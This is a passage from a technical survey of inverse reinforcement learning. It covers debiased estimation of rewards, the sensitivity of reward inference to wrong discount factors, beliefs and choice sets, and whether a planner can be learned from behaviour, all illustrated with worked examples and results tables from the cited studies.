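The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error of the estimated Q-function, based on a preliminary set of weights. The factor λ measures how much an error in Q(s, a) would change the score. Such an error also affects the values of states that lead to s, so the observer estimates λ by running the regressions backwards, from each state and action to the ones before it.

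The observer has to split the sample, estimating the first-stage functions on one half and using them in the adjusted equation on the other. The observer then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Without splitting, the linear method's adjustment would be exactly zero, because it is built from averages that the first-stage weights make zero in the data used to fit them.

Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that the resulting weights have an error of order 1/√n and an approximately normal distribution, even with continuous states. They also note that the nested fixed point method is more precise when the transition probabilities are fully known.

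In their simulations, the adjustment made the estimates worse. They simulated 3,000 firms deciding whether to enter a market, with two periods of data, five continuous state variables, seven unknown weights and a γ of 0.95. The table gives the mean squared error summed over the seven weights, from 1,000 simulations, and the computing time for each.

| Method | Error without adjustment | Error with adjustment | Seconds without | Seconds with |
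|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.33 | 3.70 |
| Regressions with random forests | 0.067 | 0.097 | 44.7 | 76.6 |

Adusumilli and Eckardt explain that the unadjusted estimates had little bias to remove, perhaps because the firm's decisions affected only one of the state variables. Splitting the sample in two added variance, which splitting it into more parts might have reduced. The larger gain came from treating the state variables as continuous. A conventional estimator that sorted them into coarse categories had a total error of 1.109, more than ten times that of any method in the table.

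### Debiasing a particular quantity

These methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the observer doesn't know which features matter, a flexible reward is safer, but then there is no short list of weights to adjust. Van der Laan and colleagues instead adjust the estimate of the single quantity the observer wants to know, which could be the value of a policy, the effect of removing an option, or a summary of the anchored reward such as Zurcher's replacement cost.

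Since ln π is itself a compatible reward, the target is a function of the policy and the transitions, which the observer can estimate from the record, although some targets also need an anchor. The estimate is the plug-in value plus the average of an adjustment over the recorded steps. When the target is the value of a fixed policy π₁, the adjustment is

w(s) × [π₁(a | s)/π̂(a | s) − 1] + w(s) × π₁(a | s)/π̂(a | s) × (temporal-difference error)

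Here w(s) compares the discounted number of visits that π₁ would make to state s with the state's frequency in the data. The first part deals with errors in the policy and the second with errors in the transitions and the value function.

In the running example, suppose the observer wants to know how much more always working is worth than always resting, starting from a fresh morning. The answer is 5.04 for every compatible reward. If the observer estimates the probability of resting when fresh as 0.19, the plug-in value of always resting is 10 × ln 0.19, or −16.61. But the person rests on 20 per cent of fresh mornings, so the ratio in the first part averages 0.2/0.19, or 1.053. Someone who always rests has a discounted total of ten fresh mornings, so the adjustment adds 10 × (1.053 − 1), or 0.53, which brings the value to −16.08, close to the true −16.09. The next table shows the difference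 between the two policies for three estimates, assuming the transitions are known and the record is long enough for the averages to be exact.

| Estimated probability of resting when fresh | Plug-in difference | Adjusted difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 5.56 | 5.02 | 5.04 |
| 0.10 | 12.08 | 1.97 | 5.04 |
| 0.02 | 28.26 | −61.92 | 5.04 |

The adjustment nearly eliminates a small error, roughly halves a larger one and makes a very large one much worse. It extrapolates linearly from the estimated policy, which works only if the true policy is close to the estimate.

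van der Laan and colleagues make this precise by requiring the error in ln π̂ to shrink faster than n to the power −1/4. With 10,000 trajectories, that power is 0.1, and its square, 0.01, is the size of ordinary sampling error. Many flexible learners can meet this requirement, although they cannot reach the 1/√n rate that a plug-in estimate would need. Errors in the transition part enter as products, so a poor estimate of one ingredient does little harm if its partner is accurate.

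As before, the observer estimates the first-stage functions on data kept separate from the data used for the adjustment. To form a confidence interval, the observer calculates each trajectory's contribution to the estimate, including the adjustment. The standard error is the standard deviation of these contributions divided by √n, and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Without further assumptions, no other regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

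van der Laan and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents with two continuous state variables and four actions. They estimated the value of a fixed policy and the value of the softmax policy that an agent would adopt under changed conditions of choice. The errors below are root mean squares over 300 runs, and coverage is the share of intervals that contained the true value.

| Target | Trajectories | Plug-in error | Adjusted error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
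|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.110 | 0.084 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 97.0% |
| Re-optimised policy | 2,500 | 0.130 | 0.072 | 90.0% |
| Re-optimised policy | 5,000 | 0.093 | 0.047 | 91.3% |
| Re-optimised policy | 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 94.3% |

Here the plug-in estimates had substantial bias, unlike in the market-entry simulations. For the fixed policy, the bias grew with more data, from 0.046 at 2,500 trajectories to 0.082 at 10,000. The adjustment reduced the bias at 10,000 trajectories to 0.014 and hardly changed the spread of the estimates. The intervals were somewhat too narrow in the smaller samples. With 300 runs, chance alone moves the coverage figures by a little over one percentage point.

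They also applied the method to 731 episodes of illness among employed Americans in 1987, using a 1998 model by the economist Donna Gilleskie. Each day, a sick person chooses whether to work and whether to see a doctor. With a daily γ of 0.95, ruling out doctor visits in the first three days would lower the expected discounted number of visits by 0.225, with an interval from 0.197 to 0.253. In a second application, with 2,104 couples, removing the option of sterilisation had no clear effect on births, because most of the couples affected would switch to temporary contraception. The estimated change was −0.004, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.011.

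Restricting doctor visits also raised the estimated policy value by 0.38. Patients would not necessarily be better off, because the calculation includes only the reward r and not the unseen influences, such as a worrying symptom, that lead some people to see a doctor early. Losing an option cannot help people who choose optimally given what they know, as economists assume, but it could help if early visits are random mistakes, as in the machine-learning explanation of noise.

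### Rare actions, wrong anchors and wrong models

The adjustment divides by the estimated probability of an action, so rare actions remain a problem even when the policy estimate is exact. In the example of the value of always resting, with a record of 5,000 fresh mornings, the first part of the adjustment has a standard error of about 0.28 if the person rests on one fresh morning in five. If the person rests on one in a thousand, the standard error is about 4.5, because the result depends on roughly five mornings. Clipping would limit the noise but bring back bias. States that the policy would visit often but the record seldom contains have a similar effect, because w(s) is large for them.

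Van der Laan and colleagues exclude the worst cases by assumption. They require that every action have at least some minimum probability in every state, and that every action be able to lead directly from any state to any other. Zurcher's buses violate the second condition, because the mileage on an engine never falls while he keeps it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the buses, but the method could still work for them, because the conditions are sufficient and may not all be necessary.

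The confidence intervals account only for estimation error, so they leave out uncertainty about γ. In the illness data, van der Laan and colleagues anchored the reward by setting it to zero for working without seeing a doctor. The inferred reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor on the first day of illness was then 0.18 with a γ of 0.90 and 0.86 with a γ of 0.99. The interval for the 0.18 estimate runs from −0.08 to 0.43, which excludes 0.86.

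If the anchor is wrong, the adjusted estimate converges on the wrong reward. The adjustment also does not correct for a wrong behavioural model. In the example where the coffee had run out, it would leave the inferred preference for tea at 0.85, because the estimated share of tea choices was already correct.

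## What if the assumed link between preferences and behaviour is wrong?

If the person who works on 80 per cent of fresh mornings and 30 per cent of tired ones never thinks about tomorrow, the log-odds of working equal the difference in reward between working and resting. Working is then worth 1.39 more than resting when the person is fresh and 0.85 less when tired. An observer who knows the policy exactly but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 again infers that working is worth 2.51 when fresh and 0.28 when tired, with resting worth 0. The observer therefore concludes that the person quite likes working when tired, when in fact the person dislikes it.

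More data make the observer more confident without correcting the error. The 95 per cent interval for the reward for working when tired is about 0.07 to 0.49 after 1,000 days and 0.26 to 0.30 after 100,000 days. The true value, −0.85, is far outside both. The fit is perfect, so it does not reveal the error either.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls the result a model-implied reward, meaning the reward that would explain the policy if the behavioural model were true. It may differ from the agent's actual reward. An assistant that used it to choose for this person one day at a time would make them work on mornings when they are tired.

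A discount factor of 0.9 poorly describes someone who ignores the future. It is harder to say whether a nearly correct model of behaviour leads to a nearly correct inferred reward, and two groups of researchers have given answers that seem to conflict.

### A tiny departure with a large effect

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in a behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the excess log loss from predicting a person's actions with the model's policy for the true reward instead of the policy the person actually follows. It is zero if the two policies are the same.

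Their first theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any record of choices and any divergence above zero, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the model but whose reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The error is comparable to the whole range of possible parameters. The theorem holds even if every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take.

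An example adapted from theirs shows how this can happen. Someone sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes their taste, with values near 0 for low settings and near 1 for high ones. An observer who sees a single choice, at the very top of the dial, and assumes softmax choice will infer that θ is near 1. But this person deviates from softmax when θ is below 0.001, becoming a billion times more likely than a softmax agent to choose a setting within a tiny window at the top. A θ near 0 therefore explains the recorded choice much better.

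If the window is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, the quirk affects about three choices in ten million, so the softmax model is almost perfect. But a real record would then hardly ever contain such a choice. Hong and colleagues themselves object that the construction places the person's bias at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible person and record, but it gives little reason to expect such a failure in practice.

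### When a small error stays small

Their second theorem gives a guarantee on average over the records that the person might produce. If θ* is the true parameter and θ̃ the inferred one, then

average of |θ̃ − θ*|² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The theorem assumes that only one parameter fits best and that the policies are *strongly log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c.

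With unlimited data, the inferred parameter has the lowest log loss under the assumed model, and the true parameter's log loss is higher by at most the divergence. If the divergence is small and the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least c, the true parameter must be close to the inferred one.

The example where the coffee had run out tests the theorem's bound. The true reward gap is zero, for which the observer's model predicts tea on 50 per cent of mornings instead of the actual 70, giving a divergence of 0.082. The curvature in this problem is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of tea. It is at least 0.21 for all gaps between zero and the inferred 0.85, so the theorem limits the error to √(2 × 0.082/0.21), or about 0.89, and the actual error is 0.85.

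The bound is much weaker if the observer cannot rule out strong preferences in advance. If the gap could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to about 5. Nearly one-sided choices have little curvature, for the same reason that rare actions make rewards hard to estimate. The theorem bounds the square of the error, so the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit.

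Log-concavity fails when an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where going up from the centre is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Someone who goes up could therefore have a low or a high θ, and a slight error in the model may move the best fit from one end of the range to the other. Hong and colleagues do not establish how common such cases are.

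They also bound the divergence for two specific biases. For a person who discounts by γ* when the observer assumes γ̃, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

A similar bound covers people with false beliefs about how their actions change the world. Both bounds shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be extremely loose. If the person who works or rests has a discount factor of 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.90, the formula allows a divergence of about 9, while the actual divergence is less than 0.00001.

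### Experiments with biased agents

Hong and colleagues tested the theory on eight-by-four grids. An agent could head for a distant goal worth 3, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and had to avoid getting trapped in lava. It moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The observer knew everything about the reward except the value of the goal, which could lie between 1 and 4. It assumed that the agent made softmax choices, had correct beliefs and used a discount factor of 0.98.

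Some of the simulated agents underestimated the chance of slipping, which made the dangerous route to the goal look safer than it was. Others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the waypoint. The researchers calculated, rather than sampled, how often each agent would visit each square, so the errors came only from the wrong model. On all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew gradually with the divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

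The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others were still learning to fly.

For the final test, ten people played the game with simplified controls, and the researchers trained a cloned policy on their combined flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways to reach an off-centre pad. The researchers mixed the cloned policy with a near-optimal one and used the mixture as the observer's model. The error in the inferred position fell as the cloned policy's share of the mixture rose.

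These results suggest that a small modelling error is unlikely to make the inference suddenly fail in such tasks. But in every experiment the unknown part of the reward was a single number within a narrow range, so the observer knew too much in advance to mistake shaping for preference. The test with people also improved the model by moving it straight towards the policy that had generated the data, which a psychologist working on a better model cannot do directly.

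### Which wrong models preserve the ranking of policies?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop these restrictions and allow any reward function. They also assume unlimited data, so that the observer finds a reward that reproduces the person's policy exactly under the assumed model. They call that model robust to a particular kind of departure if every reward found this way is equivalent to the true one. The same must hold when the model is correct, and for any policy the person might follow, some reward must reproduce it under the model.

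Two rewards are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the results for three common behavioural models. Skalse and Abate use "Boltzmann rationality" only for the version of softmax choice in which Q does not account for noise in the agent's own future choices. They call the version that does, which the work-and-rest example uses, "maximal causal entropy".

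| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong noise level only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong noise level only |

Boltzmann rationality assumes that people choose an option more often the more strongly they prefer it. If someone instead takes their favourite drink on 60 per cent of mornings, however strongly they prefer it, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would still identify the favourite but would misjudge the strength of the preference.

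Assuming the wrong noise level does not change the ranking because it multiplies every reward by the same factor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that if an agent's noise differs from the assumed level, the loss in the observer's noise-adjusted objective is at most proportional to the square of the relative mismatch.

None of the three models can tolerate a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities if the best policies must stay exactly the same. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in either would at least leave the policies similar. To check this, they needed a way to measure how different two rewards are.

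### Measuring the distance between rewards

The size of the difference between two reward functions can be misleading. Doubling every reward produces a large difference without changing which policies are better. Rewards of 0.01 for tea and 0 for coffee are very close to rewards of 0 for tea and 0.01 for coffee, but they rank the drinks in opposite orders.

*STARC metrics*, short for standardised reward comparison, avoid both problems. Skalse and several colleagues introduced them in *STARC* (2023). The version that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use has three steps:

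1. For each reward, find the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping or redistribution. Size here means the square root of the sum of squares.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the distance between the two standardised rewards.

*Redistribution* is possible when the reward depends on the next state as well as on the state and action. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for both states has the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other.

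The distance runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards, whose standardised versions are at right angles, are about 0.71 apart. For the person who never thinks about tomorrow, the true and inferred rewards are 0.35 apart when the calculation uses a discount factor of 0.9.

A STARC distance also limits how much true reward someone can lose by acting on the wrong reward. If they switch to a policy that scores higher under the inferred reward, their loss, as a share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. There is always some such switch for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

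Using this measure, Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for either version of softmax choice to keep the error below a given size. The person must behave exactly as the assumed model would predict for some reward within that distance of their own. This condition covers every kind of departure from the model, but it is hard to check for a real person.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

The 2024 paper overturned its authors' earlier presumption. If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's, and actions have any effect on the next state, a STARC distance below 0.5 is not guaranteed. The theorem applies to any behavioural model in which shaping leaves the policy unchanged, including all three models in the table.

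The work-and-rest example shows why. The person's discount factor is now 0.89. The observer knows the policy exactly but assumes a discount factor of 0.90. The true reward favours working when fresh and resting when tired. The next table shows what the observer would infer with three different anchors. It compares policies using the person's own discount factor.

| Assumed reward for resting | Best policy under the inferred reward | STARC distance from the true reward |
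|---|---|---|
| The same in both states | Work when fresh, rest when tired | 0.004 |
| 199 higher when fresh | Always work | 0.37 |
| 301 higher when tired | Always rest | 0.61 |

All three inferred rewards reproduce the person's behaviour perfectly under the observer's model. If the observer used the right discount factor, they would also rank policies correctly, because they would differ from the true reward only by shaping. When the observer's discount factor is off by 0.01, one per cent of the value that shaping moves between days does not cancel. If shaping moves enough value, this remainder can outweigh the true reward.

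The required shifts are far larger than the rewards of 2.51 and 0.28. No sensible observer would assume that resting is worth 199 more on a fresh morning, in units of the noise. But the required shift shrinks as the mismatch grows. If the person's discount factor were 0.5, an anchor that made resting about 2.1 more rewarding when fresh would be enough to make always working look best. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount future rewards vary widely, so a mismatch larger than 0.01 is quite possible.

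People may not have a single discount factor. Someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Behavioural scientists often describe such choices with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the discount rate is high for short delays and falls as the delay grows. Skalse and Abate find in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that, even with a correct behavioural model, such agents' behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

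### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

A mismatch in the transition probabilities has the same kind of effect, whether the observer or the person is mistaken about the world, because the person acts on their own beliefs. Suppose the discount factor is again 0.9 and the reward for resting is 0, but the person wrongly believes that resting when tired leads to a fresh morning only half the time. The policy of 80 and 30 per cent then implies rewards for working of 3.44 when fresh and 0.18 when tired. An observer who assumes the person's beliefs are accurate infers 2.51 and 0.28 instead.

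Skalse and Abate prove that any mismatch in the transition probabilities, however small, also removes the guarantee of a distance below 0.5. They illustrate this with a grid on which the agent sometimes slips. An agent trying to move right goes straight, diagonally up, or diagonally down, each with probability one third. A reward of 1 for each of these movements averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. With matching rewards for the other directions, the observer cannot tell the two rewards apart on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, one reward favours moving right and the other favours moving left.

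If slips happened only 1 per cent of the time, the second reward would have to give 199 for each diagonal to keep the same average. As with the discount factor, a tiny mismatch does serious harm only when the rewards are very large.

### Nearly indifferent agents

Skalse and Abate also ask whether a behavioural model is robust to any other small departure, as long as the person's policy stays close to the one the model predicts. This would also cover estimation error. They prove that a model is robust in this sense only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model meets this condition under STARC, and both versions of softmax choice are continuous.

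In the tea and coffee example, a reward gap of 0.01 in favour of tea gives a 50.25 per cent chance of choosing tea, and the same gap in favour of coffee gives a 49.75 per cent chance. The two policies are almost the same, but the rewards are at the maximum STARC distance of 1. An observer would need roughly 160,000 mornings to tell reliably whether the person's chance of choosing tea is above or below 50 per cent.

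In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate expect rewards close to zero to be unlikely, but excluding them would not be enough, as the 2024 theorem shows. Adding 10 to the rewards for both drinks makes them large without changing the gap between them. The observer would have to assume a minimum gap, which means assuming that the person isn't nearly indifferent.

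How much this result matters depends on why the choices are close to even. If the person hardly cares which drink they get, serving the wrong one does almost no harm. STARC still scores this as the worst possible mistake because it measures the loss as a share of what is at stake, however small that is. But if a patient chooses almost at random between two treatments because the leaflet is confusing, the difference in value between the treatments is small only relative to the noise, and the wrong one could do serious harm.

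### Why the two lines of work reach different conclusions

The theorems of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate are consistent. Hong and colleagues' reassuring bound assumes a known family of rewards in which only one member fits best. This assumption rules out the arbitrary reward shaping behind Skalse and Abate's results on discount factors and transitions. For example, if the reward for resting is fixed at the same value in both states, changing the assumed discount factor by 0.01 changes the inferred rewards for working by only 0.0125.

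They also count different things as large errors. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters, so reversing a preference of 0.01 counts as a tiny error, while doubling every reward counts as a large one even though it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate criticise this choice of distance, and also object that several rewards usually fit equally well and that Hong and colleagues leave the log-concavity condition largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their discussion of limitations.

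The third difference is between average and worst cases. A single pair of rewards can make a model fail Skalse and Abate's definition, even if nobody is likely to have either reward. They suggest a less strict version, in which the observer considers only a set of plausible rewards. If the true reward has a 95 per cent chance of being in the set, and the model is robust within the set, the inferred reward has at least a 95 per cent chance of being close to the true one.

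Restricting the rewards therefore makes a slightly wrong model tolerable, but the justification for the restriction has to come from outside the choice data. Knowing that a game has one landing pad is a good justification, while assuming that rest is equally pleasant for tired and rested people is a weaker one. Larger modelling errors can do damage even with a sensible restriction, as the example of the short-sighted person shows. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with several models from behavioural psychology confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Some researchers therefore try to learn the behavioural model from data as well, but this has its own difficulties.

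### When the observer is wrong about the options

The missing coffee is an example of *choice-set misspecification*, in which the observer is wrong about which options the agent had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but the shopper never notices it. An observer who assumes that the shopper compared the two packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

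They simulated such mistakes in four 20-by-20 grid environments, where a route's reward depended on its length, how much lava it crossed and whether it reached a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming the person had chosen from a different set. The table shows average regret, which here means the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Each row summarises 24 pairs of sets, and "best route" means the best in either set.

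| Could the person take the best route? | Robot's mistake about the options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added some false options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Did both | −0.001 |
| No | Added some false options | 0.228 |
| No | Did both | 2.059 |

When the person could take the best route, the robot's mistakes about which routes were available made little difference on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same route from the real set as from the set the robot assumes, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. Any pair of sets that misleads the robot is then offset by the swapped pair, which helps it by the same amount. But the robot tended to be too sure of the reward when it left out real options, and not sure enough when it added false ones.

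The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst route in the robot's assumed set. In one case, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. All the alternatives the robot considered were shorter and crossed less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted long routes with a lot of lava. Such reversals were rare. The median regret was zero in every row, and a few extreme cases, with regret of up to 24.7, account for much of the average of 2.059.

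These sets were random, but an ordinary misunderstanding can have a similar effect. In a separate test, the person took "goal" to mean the place to finish, so they considered only routes that ended there. The robot treated the goal as one feature among others and also considered a route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The person's best available route was long and crossed lava, and the robot's resulting inference led to a regret of 0.666.

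Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options when in doubt, since this makes the disastrous reversals less likely. Inference can still go wrong, as it does in the peanut and missing coffee examples, which both involve assuming too many options. If the person chooses something outside the assumed set, the observer learns that the set is wrong. Otherwise, the observer may have to ask what the person considered. When developers show annotators exactly two of a language model's answers to compare, they know which options were available, though annotators may still overlook part of what they are shown.

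## Can the link between preferences and behaviour be learned from data?

An observer who doubts the behavioural model could try to learn both the model and the reward from the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns an agent's reward into its policy, including all of the agent's reasoning, habits and mistakes. A behavioural model is the observer's guess at the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knows the policy perfectly cannot rule out any reward from the policy alone.

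### One policy, four possible people

The table gives four explanations for why the person works on 80 per cent of fresh mornings and 30 per cent of tired ones. Each combines a planner with a reward, and resting is always worth 0.

| Planner | Reward for working when fresh | Reward for working when tired |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice, discount factor 0.9 | 2.51 | 0.28 |
| Softmax choice, ignoring tomorrow | 1.39 | −0.85 |
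| Softmax choice, discount factor 0.9, after reversing the sign of every reward | −2.51 | −0.28 |
| Fixed habit, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

All four produce the same policy. The sign-reversing planner describes someone who dislikes working and reliably does what is bad for them, while the habit describes someone who wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann's whole proof is that the habit would fit any other reward too, because it returns the observed policy whatever the reward is.

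This ambiguity is more serious than shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and which a second environment can resolve. The far-sighted person and the sign-reversing person rank policies in opposite orders, but they behave the same in every environment because the two sign reversals cancel, so changing the environment cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann include a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an assistant follows on the person's behalf, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

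### Does simplicity select the right explanation?

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule that philosophers call Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They argue in four steps that the rule does not help:

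1. Take any program that outputs a planner and reward that fit the person. With one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", it outputs the policy.
2. Take any program that outputs the policy. With another short instruction, "follow this policy whatever the reward, and set the reward to zero", it outputs the habit explanation.
3. Therefore K(habit, zero reward) ≤ K(planner, reward) + c for every planner and reward that fit, where c is the length of the extra instructions. The habit explanation is at most c longer than the shortest one.
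4. A short instruction to reverse both the planner and the reward turns any explanation into its opposite, so opposite explanations have nearly the same length.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the argument assumes a language in which these instructions are short. Ordinary languages meet this condition, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent one in which a single character stands for the person's true planner and reward.

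Even in an ordinary language, the first three steps show only that the habit explanation is nearly as short as the shortest one, not that it is shorter than the true explanation. Suppose the shortest way to describe a person's behaviour is to write down their real planner and reward and apply the planner to the reward. The program for the habit explanation must then contain both, so it is slightly longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits would make the habit explanation about a million times less likely than the true one.

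Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the policy alone. One of their arguments is that a reasonable explanation has to put a number on every bias. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the explanation would have to include the size of the error for each. They also argue that people disagree about what counts as an error. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and that some changed their minds when they heard arguments for the other side.

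These arguments make the conjecture plausible but do not settle it. A complete description of someone's policy would include what they say when asked about their own mistakes, so it may already contain some of the extra information.

The fourth step does not depend on the conjecture. A planner that looks for the lowest total reward is as simple as one that looks for the highest, so a simplicity prior does not favour a person who pursues what they want over one who pursues the opposite. Taking computing time into account does not help either, because following a habit takes no longer than following the policy. Some have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could still explain half the person's behaviour by habit and the other half by a reward for doing whatever the person does.

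### Deciding what counts as a mistake

People often judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, the assumption that people usually do what is good for them rules out the sign-reversing planner.

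In their example, a poker player named Alice holds a full house and has to decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. She calls, perhaps because she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confident manner has persuaded her that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but combined with these different beliefs they lead to the same call.

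Looking inside Alice's head might show whether she wants money or Bob. She wants money if her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, and she wants Bob if it estimates them from his manner and calls when she is likely to lose. But this requires knowing that the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, which is hard to establish for a brain. Watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would also let us infer her goal, if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

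An observer's assumptions also determine whether they can recognise manipulation. If an advertiser tricks people into buying something, an observer who treats every purchase as rational concludes that those people wanted it. An observer who allows for mistakes can conclude that the advertisement changed people's choices but not their preferences.

### Training a neural network to plan like the agent

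Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the planner if the observer added such assumptions. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. An observer who instead blames impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

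The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. It contains an approximate version of the Bellman calculation, with adjustable weights that can represent different ways of planning. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, the observer can adjust the weights to fit a known reward and policy, or hold the weights fixed and adjust the reward to fit a known policy.

All their methods assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. They then tried two ways of ruling out the degenerate explanations:

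- **Known rewards.** The network learns the planner from tasks in which the observer knows the agent's reward, and the observer uses it to infer rewards in the other tasks.
- **Near-optimality.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent. The observer then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real agent, in the hope that the planner stays close to its starting point.

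The tests placed six kinds of simulated agent in random 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One kind was optimal, one could see only nearby rewards, two discounted the future hyperbolically, and two misjudged the chance of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version that made softmax choices. The observer had 8,000 policies from each agent. In the method with known rewards, 7,000 of these policies came with their rewards, and the observer had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

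Shah and colleagues then computed the best policy for each inferred reward and measured how much true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The next table shows their results averaged over the six noiseless agents, the six noisy ones, and all twelve. For the last row, they replaced the network with an exact calculation of how an optimal agent would plan.

| Planner | Noiseless agents | Noisy agents | All |
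|---|---|---|---|
| Network imitating an optimal agent | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network imitating a softmax agent | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network starting near-optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner has some benefit, but that the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network outweighs it. This is true for the noiseless agents, even though most of them were biased. For noisy agents, the exact calculation does far worse than either learned planner because it assumes too little noise. Over all twelve agents, both learned planners do much better than the exact calculation. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that an exact calculation is better when its assumption about noise is roughly right.

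Much of the learned planners' advantage comes from adapting to the amount of noise. The clearest evidence that a network learned a bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. For these agents, the network trained on known rewards earned about 99 per cent of the maximum, while the network that assumed softmax choice earned 75 to 77 per cent. The network that started near-optimal earned 76 to 77 per cent, so the gain for these agents came from the tasks with known rewards.

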